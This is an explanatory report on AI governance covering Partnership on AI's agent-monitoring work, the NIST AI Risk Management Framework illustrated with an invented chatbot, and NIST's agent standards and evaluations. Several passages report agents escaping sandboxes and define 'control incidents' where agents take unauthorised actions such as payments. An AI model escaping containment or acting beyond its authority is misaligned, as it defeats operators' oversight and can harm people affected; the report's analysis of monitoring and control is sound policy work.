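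Thirteen people wrote the report. Three worked at PAI, one at OpenAI, one at Microsoft and one at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The others came from universities, research institutes and nonprofits. One of them was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also gave PAI seed funding for its work on monitoring, according to Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*.

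The most obvious objection to monitoring is that it can cost about as much as running the agents. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) offers a partial answer. (Madhulika Srikumar of PAI also co-wrote the 2025 report.) Anthropic's system for spotting policy violations in its models' answers once added 23 per cent to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1 per cent by running a check that needs little computing on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first check flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to treat agents similarly and watch the riskiest ones most closely. The saving may be smaller for agents, because their failures can build up over many steps, and someone still has to review the alerts.

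Some people would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them, but Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted. Events in 2026 support their argument: the OECD's database records that agents from several developers got out of sandboxes or test environments. These escapes also expose a weakness in PAI's report, which lists work in such environments among the reversible kinds of action. A company that had relaxed its monitoring because its agent was in a sandbox would have been watching the agent least closely when it escaped.

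Monitoring also needs records, and Srikumar and Nguyen call for a common format that shows which model an agent used, which tools it called and what data it reached. In October 2026 PAI published *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Srikumar and Eric Mibuari, which is listed in its *Resource Library*. According to PAI, the paper found that the software frameworks used to build agents do not consistently produce the records businesses need. The International Organization for Standardization is still at an early stage of planning standards for agents, and PAI argues in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that voluntary frameworks like its own are essential in the meantime. This is a fair argument for having some guidance, but it doesn't show that companies use PAI's guidance.

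PAI imposes no penalty on a company that ignores its advice on agents. But if the company keeps no proper records and its agent sends money to the wrong person, it may never find out why.

### The AI Incident Database

PAI also helped start a public record of AI failures. In November 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, modeled on the databases that the aviation industry uses to learn from accidents. The engineer Sean McGregor led the project. In 2022 a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, took over running the database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident.

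PAI's guidance on foundation models suggests that companies contribute anonymised data to the incident database. A company that declines loses nothing directly, but editors do not need its permission to add an incident that journalists have covered. Editors will miss failures that are not known outside the company, which is also the main gap in the OECD's monitor.

### The Global AI Progress Hub

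PAI's newest project is meant to show whether companies and others do what they have promised. On 6 July 2026, during the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, PAI announced a Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. Organisations will use the hub to record their actions, progress and results, according to PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). PAI also plans to track actions that follow from international summits. The annual report will assess whether these efforts make a difference.

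The Partnership on AI (PAI) called the two projects the world's first public record of responsible AI in action. This claim is hard to reconcile with the OECD's Hiroshima reports, which have been public since 2025. The hub is broader than those reports, covering effects on jobs and human relationships and taking entries from organisations that do not develop AI. The early contributors that PAI named are not AI developers: BBC StoryWorks, the BBC's commercial content studio, and a series on AI for middle powers run by the think tank New America. Neither can reveal much about how a frontier developer tests its models.

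PAI will not open the hub to the public until spring 2027. In its announcement, PAI did not say who will judge the entries, what indicators they will use or when the first report will appear. It said only that a multi-stakeholder community would guide the method and that the assessment would be independent. Keeping it independent will take effort, because PAI gets about half its revenue from companies and partners are helping to pay for this project. PAI would be safest naming assessors who receive no money from the organisations they judge, and publishing their method before the first results.

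Finlay said at the launch that responsible AI has enough principles but lacks proof. She is right, though unchecked entries will not provide that proof, and the Hiroshima reports have not either. PAI also has to decide what to do about companies that submit nothing. A careless developer can stay out of the hub without consequence if it shows only volunteers. Listing every major developer, with a blank beside those that have not contributed, would at least let customers and journalists ask why.

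## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework works

Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), whereas PAI wrote its guidance by choice. The framework lists 72 things an organisation should have in place to deal with the risks of the AI it builds or uses. NIST does not set out how safe a system has to be, and most arguments about the framework concern the lack of such a standard.

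### What Congress ordered

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of that year's defence bill. The Act gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to develop the framework with companies and other public bodies, and specified that it be voluntary. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires the framework to provide methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks. The framework must also define terms such as safety, transparency, fairness and bias, and include case studies. It may not require anyone to use a particular product.

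NIST published a concept paper in December 2021 and drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year deadline. NIST describes the process as consensus-driven, but its staff settled the text, so no company could block it.

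### Risk and the seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST doesn't say how to combine the two, but the simplest way is to multiply them. An error that occurs in one chat in a thousand and costs a customer $50 would carry a risk of 5 cents per chat, and so would an error that occurs in one chat in a million and costs $50,000. Many people would worry more about the second error, and an organisation is free to give it more weight.

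An organisation also has to decide its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Where a law or industry rule sets a limit, NIST expects the organisation to follow it. Otherwise the organisation should "define reasonable risk tolerance" for itself, which is convenient for companies because their customers often bear the risk.

NIST comes closest to a firm rule in its advice on unacceptable risks. If an AI system is already causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, the organisation responsible should stop developing and using it until the risk can be managed. But each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is catastrophic.

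Seven characteristics make an AI system trustworthy in NIST's scheme. For a customer-service chatbot they raise questions like these:

| Characteristic | What it means | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does its intended job, and keeps doing it | How often are its answers right? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could it give advice that injures someone? |
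| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from them | Can a stranger trick it into revealing a customer's order? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can learn about the system and who answers for it | Do customers know that they are talking to software? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it works and what its output means | Can staff find out why it refused a refund? |
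| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's personal information and autonomy | What does it store from each chat? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It does not treat groups of people unjustly | Does it make more mistakes in Spanish than in English? |

Validity comes first, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it protects privacy. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, when an organisation has little data, techniques that protect people's privacy can make a model less accurate. NIST wants organisations to identify such trade-offs and explain openly how they resolve them, but it doesn't tell them which characteristic to prioritise.

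### The four functions

NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions. Each has categories, which are broad results, and subcategories, which are narrower ones:

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Set policies, responsibilities and a culture that takes risk seriously |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Work out what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong |
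| Measure | 4 | 22 | Test the system and track its risks |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decide what to do about the risks, and respond when something fails |

For example, under the category Measure 2, an organisation evaluates its systems for the trustworthy characteristics. Measure 2.11, a subcategory, covers evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The Playbook, a free online companion, suggests actions for achieving these outcomes.

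NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, move on to Map, and then return to each function as the system changes, but the order is not fixed. An organisation may also use only the categories and subcategories that suit it, because NIST does not intend the list as a checklist.

### One chatbot from plan to release

Suppose that Dogwood, an online shop that sells heaters and kitchen appliances, wants to build a customer service chatbot on a model from Alder, one of the two developers in the earlier example. Each month, the chatbot would answer 100,000 questions and save $150,000 in staff costs. Dogwood and all its numbers are invented.

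Under Govern, Dogwood makes its head of customer service responsible for the chatbot, with the power to switch it off. It adopts a rule that nobody may release an AI system before comparing its test results with a written tolerance. It also plans what to do if Alder's model fails.

Under Map, Dogwood decides that the chatbot will answer questions about delivery, refunds and how to use the products. Staff then list what could go wrong. They worry most that the chatbot will misstate the terms of a refund or warranty, or give dangerous advice, such as telling a customer to run a heater in a wet bathroom. Dogwood could be held responsible for what the chatbot writes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

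Dogwood's human staff get refund terms wrong in 0.8 per cent of their answers. Dogwood wants the chatbot to do better, so it sets a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, or 500 wrong answers a month. For dangerous advice it sets 0.01 per cent, or ten answers a month. Many people would find ten far too many, but NIST would not object to ten, one or a hundred, as long as Dogwood thought the number reasonable and wrote it down.

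Under Measure, employees who did not build the chatbot ask it 2,000 typical questions. It gets the terms wrong 24 times, a rate of 1.2 per cent. None of the answers is dangerous, but even if the true rate of dangerous answers were 0.1 per cent, ten times the tolerance, a test of this size would produce none about one time in seven. Dogwood would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

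Dogwood can run a smaller test by asking the chatbot only safety questions. Only 2 per cent of customers ask about using a product safely, and Dogwood assumes that only these questions can lead to dangerous advice. Its tolerance of one dangerous answer in 10,000 overall is then the same as one in 200 answers to safety questions. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot meets this, Dogwood needs to ask about 600 safety questions and get no dangerous answers. It asks 600 and gets nine. That rate, 1.5 per cent, means about 30 dangerous answers a month, three times the tolerance.

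Under Manage, Dogwood has to decide whether to release the chatbot, fix it or stop. Both results exceed its tolerances, so under its own rule it must not release the chatbot yet, even though releasing it at once would make money as long as nobody got hurt. If each mistake about terms costs Dogwood $40 on average, 1,200 mistakes a month would cost $48,000, far less than the chatbot saves.

Dogwood decides to fix the chatbot. It makes the chatbot copy refund terms directly from the shop's policy page, and it adds a filter that passes safety questions to a human. Then it repeats both tests with new questions:

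| Error | Tolerance, share of all answers | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund or warranty terms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Dangerous advice | 0.01% | 0.03% | None found |

The chatbot gets the terms wrong in 4 of 2,000 answers, so Dogwood can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is under 0.5 per cent. It gives no dangerous advice in response to the 600 new safety questions, and Dogwood releases the chatbot.

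The work continues after release, because NIST warns that laboratory results can differ from results in real use. Customers may ask stranger questions than Dogwood's employees did. Staff read all the chats about safe use, roughly 2,000 a month, and the head of customer service will switch the chatbot off if they find more than ten dangerous answers in a month. If the second test had gone as badly as the first, Dogwood should have abandoned the chatbot or limited it to questions about delivery.

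At every stage NIST left the most important choices to Dogwood:

| Function | What Dogwood decided for itself |
|---|---|
| Govern | Who is responsible, and whether a bad test result blocks a release |
| Map | Which uses and harms to consider, and both tolerances |
| Measure | What to ask, who marks the answers, which groups of customers to compare, and how much uncertainty to accept |
| Manage | What to fix, when to release and when to switch the chatbot off |

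Dogwood could even have raised its tolerance for wrong terms to 1.5 per cent after seeing the first result, since NIST does not forbid this. But Dogwood had already documented the lower figure, as NIST suggests, so it would have had to explain the change to anyone who later saw the records, such as an auditor or a court.

### The Generative AI Profile

Dogwood had to work out for itself what can go wrong with a chatbot. A profile saves some of that effort by fitting the framework to one technology, sector or use. An organisation can also write its own profile, describing how it manages AI risks now and how it would like to manage them. The differences between the two give it a list of things to do.

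The best-known profile covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published that July, names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. confabulation, meaning false content that the system presents with confidence;
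3. dangerous, violent or hateful content;
4. leaks and misuse of personal data;
5. damage to the environment from heavy use of computing power;
6. harmful bias, and outputs that are too much alike;
7. unhealthy relations between people and AI, such as relying on it too much;
8. large-scale misinformation and disinformation;
9. cyberattacks, both with AI and against it;
10. infringement of copyright and other intellectual property;
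11. obscene or abusive images, including of children;
12. components from other companies that nobody has checked properly.

The usual word for confabulation is "hallucination", which NIST avoids because some commenters thought it made software sound human.

Tables of suggested actions fill about 35 pages of the profile. Each action has a code that links it to a subcategory of the main framework. In MS-2.5-003, for instance, MS stands for Measure, 2.5 is the subcategory on whether a system is valid and reliable, and 003 marks the third action under it. These actions are relevant to Dogwood or Alder:

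| Code | Suggested action | What it might mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and review them when approving a release | Dogwood compares both error rates with its tolerances |
| MS-2.5-003 | Check the sources that the system cites | Dogwood confirms that the refund policy the chatbot quotes exists |
| GV-1.3-003 | Before developing a highly capable model, plan tests for weapons and hacking risks | Alder writes its test plan before it starts training |
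| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk | Alder decides in advance who can stop a release |

The second row is the most useful kind of action because it is specific and an employee can carry it out in an afternoon. The main framework has nothing so concrete. The first row is closer to what critics want, but NIST again lets the company set the thresholds.

NIST wrote actions for only some of the subcategories. The public working group that advised it concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and disclosing incidents. As a result, the profile covers the origins of content in more detail than other subjects.

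It is also dated. NIST considered only risks that already had evidence behind them and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On weapons, it relied on research that found language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in mid-2024, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. NIST said it would add risks as evidence appeared, but the July 2024 text is still the current version.

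### The revision that has not appeared

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework. More than sixteen months later, NIST has not published a revised text. Its main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, has only a notice that the revision is under way, and the "AI RMF 2.0" that some websites describe doesn't exist.

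The removals would affect the main framework less than readers of the instruction might expect, because neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the body of version 1.0. NIST might decide that the instruction also covers Measure 2.12, which concerns environmental impact. The Generative AI Profile does address misinformation, as part of one of its 12 risks and in several suggested actions.

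Diversity, by contrast, has its own category, Govern 3. One of its two subcategories calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. The other covers who oversees an AI system and how people and the system share the work, which matters for safety regardless of one's view of diversity policies. If NIST deleted the category, it would have to move this subcategory elsewhere. Fairness will probably stay in the framework, because the 2020 law requires NIST to define both fairness and bias.

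In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications" to the framework. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they asked the department to preserve the framework's core structure and functions because companies had invested heavily in using them, and praised it for being flexible and voluntary. The letter is decent evidence that large companies use the framework, and it suggests they like it partly because it leaves so much up to them.

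A revised version will presumably also have a new name, because the September 2026 order that agencies write "super intelligence" applies to new documents. The order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

### New profiles for security, infrastructure and agents

NIST has made more progress on adding to the framework than on revising it. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which it now calls the Cyber SI Profile. The draft is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but it also draws on the AI RMF. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* lists its three subjects as protecting AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. A small company with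 one security engineer would find this more helpful than the AI RMF, which does not rank its 72 subcategories. NIST's cybersecurity centre held online working sessions on the profile in spring 2026, according to NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*.

In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that would help critical infrastructure operators choose practices for managing risk when they use AI. The main framework took 13 months to go from concept paper to final text. At that pace, the profile would be ready around May 2027.

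NIST has not listed a profile for AI agents and is addressing them mainly through guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to handling computer security incidents. One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems. NIST is still considering a second part, which would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part matters more for agents, since an agent can cause harm without being hacked. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind these plans warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react. Dogwood's plan to have staff read chats afterward would be far too slow for an agent that could issue refunds by itself.

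### The case against the framework

The most common complaint is that NIST sets no thresholds. Another shop could follow the same steps as Dogwood but tolerate wrong terms in 2 per cent of answers and dangerous advice in 0.1 per cent. It could then release the first version of the chatbot, which Dogwood held back, and both shops could truthfully say they had used the NIST framework.

NIST says the right risk tolerance depends on what a system does and where an organisation uses it. An error rate that is acceptable for a shopping chatbot would be far too high for software that reads X-rays, and the framework covers both. NIST defers to the limits that regulators and industries set for their own fields. It also acknowledges that many AI risks have no agreed measure, which would make a common limit hard to apply.

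This answer is good for most uses of AI but much weaker for a few extreme risks, where context matters less. Alder and Birch have no obvious reason to set different tolerances for helping somebody make a nerve agent. NIST could set a common limit for such risks and still let Dogwood decide how many mistakes about refunds it can accept.

NIST's recent work on measurement will probably not supply common limits. In August 2026 it published a draft method for evaluating AI, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), and took comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That should make Dogwood's tests more relevant to its customers, but it will do little to make them comparable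 with anyone else's.

Critics also point out that nobody can be certified as following the framework. Many of its subcategories are too flexible for an inspector to check. For example, Measure 1.3 has organisations consult outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance may not need to consult anyone. Organisations can also choose which parts of the framework to use, so if Birch told Alder that it "uses the AI RMF", Alder still wouldn't know which tests Birch runs.

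Supporters reply that certification would be expensive for small organisations and would push NIST towards rules that are easy to check rather than useful. They can add that certification is available under a separate international standard for managing AI. Both are fair defences of the framework as a tool for companies that already want to be careful, but customers and regulators still have no easy way to tell these companies from the rest.

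A third complaint is that NIST emphasises process more than results. About half of the 72 subcategories involve documenting something, and very few require the system itself to be good. The clearest exception is Measure 2.6, which requires the organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within tolerance, though the organisation sets that tolerance itself. A company with excellent records could meet nearly all the other subcategories and still release a dangerous chatbot.

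The usual defence is that good process makes good results more likely, and in Dogwood's case it did. Without a written tolerance, the shop would have stood to benefit by $102,000 a month and had no particular reason to wait. Records also let an investigator see afterwards what the company knew and when. But the tolerance worked only because Dogwood was willing to obey it. NIST warns that the framework alone will not give organisations the right incentives, and it promised in 2023 to develop ways of measuring whether the framework makes AI more trustworthy. Until it does, the evidence that the process works consists of surveys and examples like this one.

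The framework fits frontier developers worst. NIST published version 1.0 eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the Map function works best for a system with a known purpose. Dogwood can list what its chatbot is for, but Alder cannot list every use of its model, because its customers will use it for thousands of things, some of which they have not thought of yet. NIST recognises that developers often do not know how others will use their systems. PAI's guidance deals with this better by sorting its practices by how capable a model is and how the developer releases it.

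Letting each company choose its own risk tolerance is a problem here too. If Dogwood chooses badly, it harms some of its customers and loses sales, but a bad choice by Alder could mean that its model helps someone attack a hospital or a power grid, and most of the victims would never have dealt with Alder. A company has no special right to decide how much of that risk strangers should bear.

NIST has tried to fill the gap with other documents. The Generative AI Profile recommends that developers of highly capable models plan tests for weapons and hacking risks, and plan how they would halt a dangerous system. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, also drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, mainly for model developers. NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025. These documents cover the right subject, but they are voluntary, like the framework.

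## How NIST works with companies on standards and measurement

NIST staff write documents such as the misuse guidelines, but they rely on companies for much of the knowledge in them, because companies build and test most AI systems. Anyone can comment on a draft, and any organisation with relevant skills can apply to join NIST's research consortium. Taking part mainly requires staff time, which NIST does not pay for, so large companies can take part far more than anyone else.

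### From a question to a final text

NIST usually writes guidance in something like these steps:

1. It publishes a request for information, which is a list of questions that anyone can answer. Early in 2026 it asked how to secure AI agents and took answers until 9 March.
2. It holds workshops or listening sessions, which also reach people who would not write a formal reply.
3. Staff write a first draft, sometimes after a shorter concept paper.
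4. The public comments, often for about two months.
5. Staff revise the text and publish either a final version or another draft.

Comments can become public, so lobbying through them is easier to trace than lobbying in a private meeting. For its August 2026 draft on evaluating AI, NIST asked for comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists, as well as from people who run the tests. It also warned that staff might use AI to summarise the comments. Comments on guidance have less legal force than comments on a regulation, because NIST can ignore an objection without giving a reason, while an agency that makes binding rules has to answer significant ones.

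### Zero drafts and the route to ISO

International standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), not from NIST. Committees of experts, most of whom work for companies, write them. ISO's timetable allows up to three years from the approval of a project to publication, which is a long time in AI. The process also tends to leave out people who have never worked on standards, such as social scientists or the people an AI system affects.

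NIST began a pilot in March 2025 to deal with both problems. It writes a "zero draft", a text as complete as it can make it, before a standards committee starts work. Dunietz, NIST's project lead, describes this in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as work "explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development". NIST collects suggestions for topics, publishes a concept paper on each one it selects, uses the responses to write a draft, revises it and submits it to a standards body as a proposal.

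The pilot covers two topics: testing, and documentation of what a developer should tell the public about a model or dataset. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST took comments on the first full draft until 16 September 2026. The pilot is meant to speed up standards, but it took sixteen months to produce that draft. On testing, NIST took comments on an outline until September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 the outline was still the only text NIST listed.

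The documentation draft could still be useful because it lists the items a description should or could include, which would make companies' disclosures easier to compare than their answers to the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire. The testing draft is less promising. NIST plans a general framework that will not focus on particular test methods, so it would not give auditors under the White House accord the common tests they lack.

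NIST has not named the body that will receive either draft. If NIST chose the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that represents the US in ISO, would normally submit the proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote would have to accept the project, and several would have to supply experts. Those experts would rewrite the text over several rounds. The text would become a standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that voted were in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes were against.

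Unlike in GPAI, no single country can block a standard in the ISO committee, and China is a member. Chinese experts could amend an American draft and then vote on it. The US government may dislike this, but a Chinese developer is more likely to follow a standard that its own engineers helped to write. ISO sells its standards, often for a couple of hundred dollars each, while anyone can read a NIST draft for free.

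### The consortium and its agreement

Besides taking public comments, NIST works with companies more privately through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, announced in February 2024. The consortium had more than 200 members at its launch, according to NIST, and later grew to more than 280. NIST's member list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Boeing, the Bank Policy Institute, the nonprofit Black in AI and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also members, MeriTalk reports. The consortium started with five working groups, on managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, testing what models can do, red teaming, and safety and security.

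Members of NIST's consortium sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory work with outsiders. The laboratory can share its staff, equipment and facilities, but the law does not let it give its partners money. NIST expects members to contribute expertise, along with models, data, computing infrastructure or meeting rooms. In return, members get a place in the groups that advise NIST and a full list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes. NIST does not promise that list to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the consortium has achieved.

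The agreement changed soon after President Trump returned to office. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new version. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted, dropped work on tracing where content comes from, and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The new wording does not prove that members stopped working on safety, which most of them could do without NIST, but company staff could see from it which kinds of contribution the government would welcome.

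On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop saw this as a continuation of the trend away from safety. NIST announced six task groups:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | Help to write the draft standard on testing |
| Annotation | Build tools for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and effects of AI |
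| Evaluation methods | Find the gaps in the science of testing AI |
| BENGAL | Work with a US intelligence research agency on false information, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| Documentation cards | Write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share ways to measure AI's relevance to these dangers |

The last group was a restart of an earlier one. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so there had evidently been a lull, though NIST does not say how long it lasted.

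The consortium still operates. By October it had a Task Group 8, on the abilities, monitoring and containment of agents, which commented on NIST's practices for AI agent incidents. Containing agents is safety work by any ordinary definition, so the consortium has partly returned to safety without using the word. ExecutiveGov calls the body the "NIST SI Consortium", in line with the order to write "super intelligence", but NIST's page for applicants still had "NIST AI Consortium" in its title in October.

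NIST tightly controls what members can say publicly about their collaboration. They may publish one prepared statement, which explains that they collaborate with NIST and that NIST does not endorse products, and they may repost what NIST publishes. A member that wants to publish an opinion article is supposed to send NIST the draft for review. Some of this is justified, because a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval. But the same rules could make it awkward for a civil society member to complain in public that companies dominated a task group, as Access Now complained about PAI.

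### The unfinished guidance on misuse

NIST's AI safety institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. "Dual-use" here refers to powerful models that could help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or hacking a power grid, as well as with legitimate work. For Alder, the invented developer, the draft's seven objectives come to roughly this:

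1. Before training, estimate how people might misuse the model, partly from the abilities of earlier models.
2. Decide how much risk is unacceptable, and plan how to stay below that level.
3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure how much the model would help someone to do harm.
5. Release it only when safeguards have reduced the risk enough.
6. Look for misuse after release, and respond to it.
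7. Publish enough about the risks and safeguards for outsiders to judge them.

This is stricter than the AI RMF because it connects the decision to release a model with a measured risk. An organisation that took the fifth objective seriously would sometimes have to hold a model back. But Alder sets the limit itself, as organisations do under the AI RMF.

In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST responded to comments by adding detailed advice on evaluating models and separate material on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It put more weight on marginal risk, the extra help a model gives beyond what a malicious person could already get from a search engine, a textbook or another model. It also paid more attention to models that anyone can download and to the roles of other companies after a developer releases a model.

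Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, is a sensible measure, but it is also convenient for developers. Suppose a developer called Birch has already released a model that gives dangerous advice about chemistry. Another developer, Alder, can then argue that its own model adds almost no risk, since anyone could ask Birch's. Every developer could say the same, and the total risk could still grow, because more such models would be available and some would have weaker safeguards. A developer that uses this measure needs to check how much risk its model would add if its rivals withdrew theirs.

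NIST wrote the guidance under President Biden's executive order on AI, which was its main political support. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within a week of the draft's release. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since, and the centre that wrote the draft has moved on to other subjects. Developers can use the January 2025 text, but the government has left it unfinished for more than a year and a half.

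### Standards for agents

The centre's largest standards project of 2026 is about AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February, sets out three kinds of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols, and researching security and identity. A protocol is a shared format that lets an agent exchange requests with other software. The National Science Foundation, which funds much US academic research, pays for work on open-source protocols, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

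The research on identity addresses a problem that Dogwood, the invented online shop, would soon face. Suppose an agent asks the shop to send a customer's refund to a new bank account. Dogwood needs to know which person the agent represents, and whether that person allowed it to change the account. Passwords work poorly for this, because an agent with the customer's password can do everything the customer can. A good standard would let the customer authorise only that refund, in a form that Dogwood could check.

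NIST presents security mainly as a way to get people to adopt agents, and it wants the initiative to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Security and adoption are compatible on refunds, since few people will use an agent that loses their money, but they could conflict where a safeguard slows agents down or makes them less useful. NIST set no date for a finished standard, and progress is hard to follow. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

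The ten incident practices from October are the most concrete text so far on agents that escape control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, such as making unauthorised payments. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

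Under the practices, developers should give an agent only the access it needs, be able to stop it quickly, and expect that the agent will often find any mistake in their defences. That expectation is realistic given the escapes of 2026.

The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves because an attacker gave it hidden instructions, for instance on a web page. NIST treats these as a different kind of problem because the agent was following someone's instructions. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it will not always be clear at first which kind of incident has happened. A developer would probably rather tell the public that a hacker tricked its agent than that the agent broke the rules unprompted.

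NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May and published these practices five months later, apparently without a public draft. Moving quickly had some value, but organisations outside the consortium had less chance to object to the definition.

### Testing models on data they have not seen

NIST is also trying to improve how people measure AI in general. In January 2026 its centre published a draft on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST advises evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. NIST found that benchmarks work best for stable tasks with checkable answers, and less well for subjective tasks or ones in which people work alongside the model.

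In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data it keeps secret so that no model can train on it. A hospital or laboratory can supply a dataset and a task to find out how well models perform it. A developer can submit a model to find out how it compares with others on the same data. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores.

The platform started with three tasks and one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the tasks, and the scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower is better in every row:

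| Task | What the model has to decide | Trials | Score, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether an image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether software identified a set of genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

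The genome result is worse than guessing. The score is the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Always answering "yes" would score 0.5, because it would produce every possible false alarm and no misses. Tossing a coin would also score 0.5 on average. The model scored 0.56, and the range excludes 0.5, so reversing all its answers would have lowered its error.

Whether the model's score for quantum dots is good depends on how NIST calculates it. The model gives a probability for each of three possibilities, so an uninformed guess would be one third for each. Assuming the experts' labels are all definite, that guess would score 0.22 if NIST averages the squared errors over the three probabilities, which is better than the model's score. If NIST adds the errors instead, the guess would score 0.67, and the model did well. The public safety score looks good, but it weights misses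 and false alarms differently, so it is not a plain error rate.

NIST calls the system "Example Model 1" and discloses only that it is open-source and came out in the autumn of 2025. These first scores therefore demonstrate the platform and can't be used to judge the leading models of late 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period began in August. NIST is accepting only a few more models and tests in the first of four phases, and has given no dates for the later phases. It eventually wants hundreds of tests.

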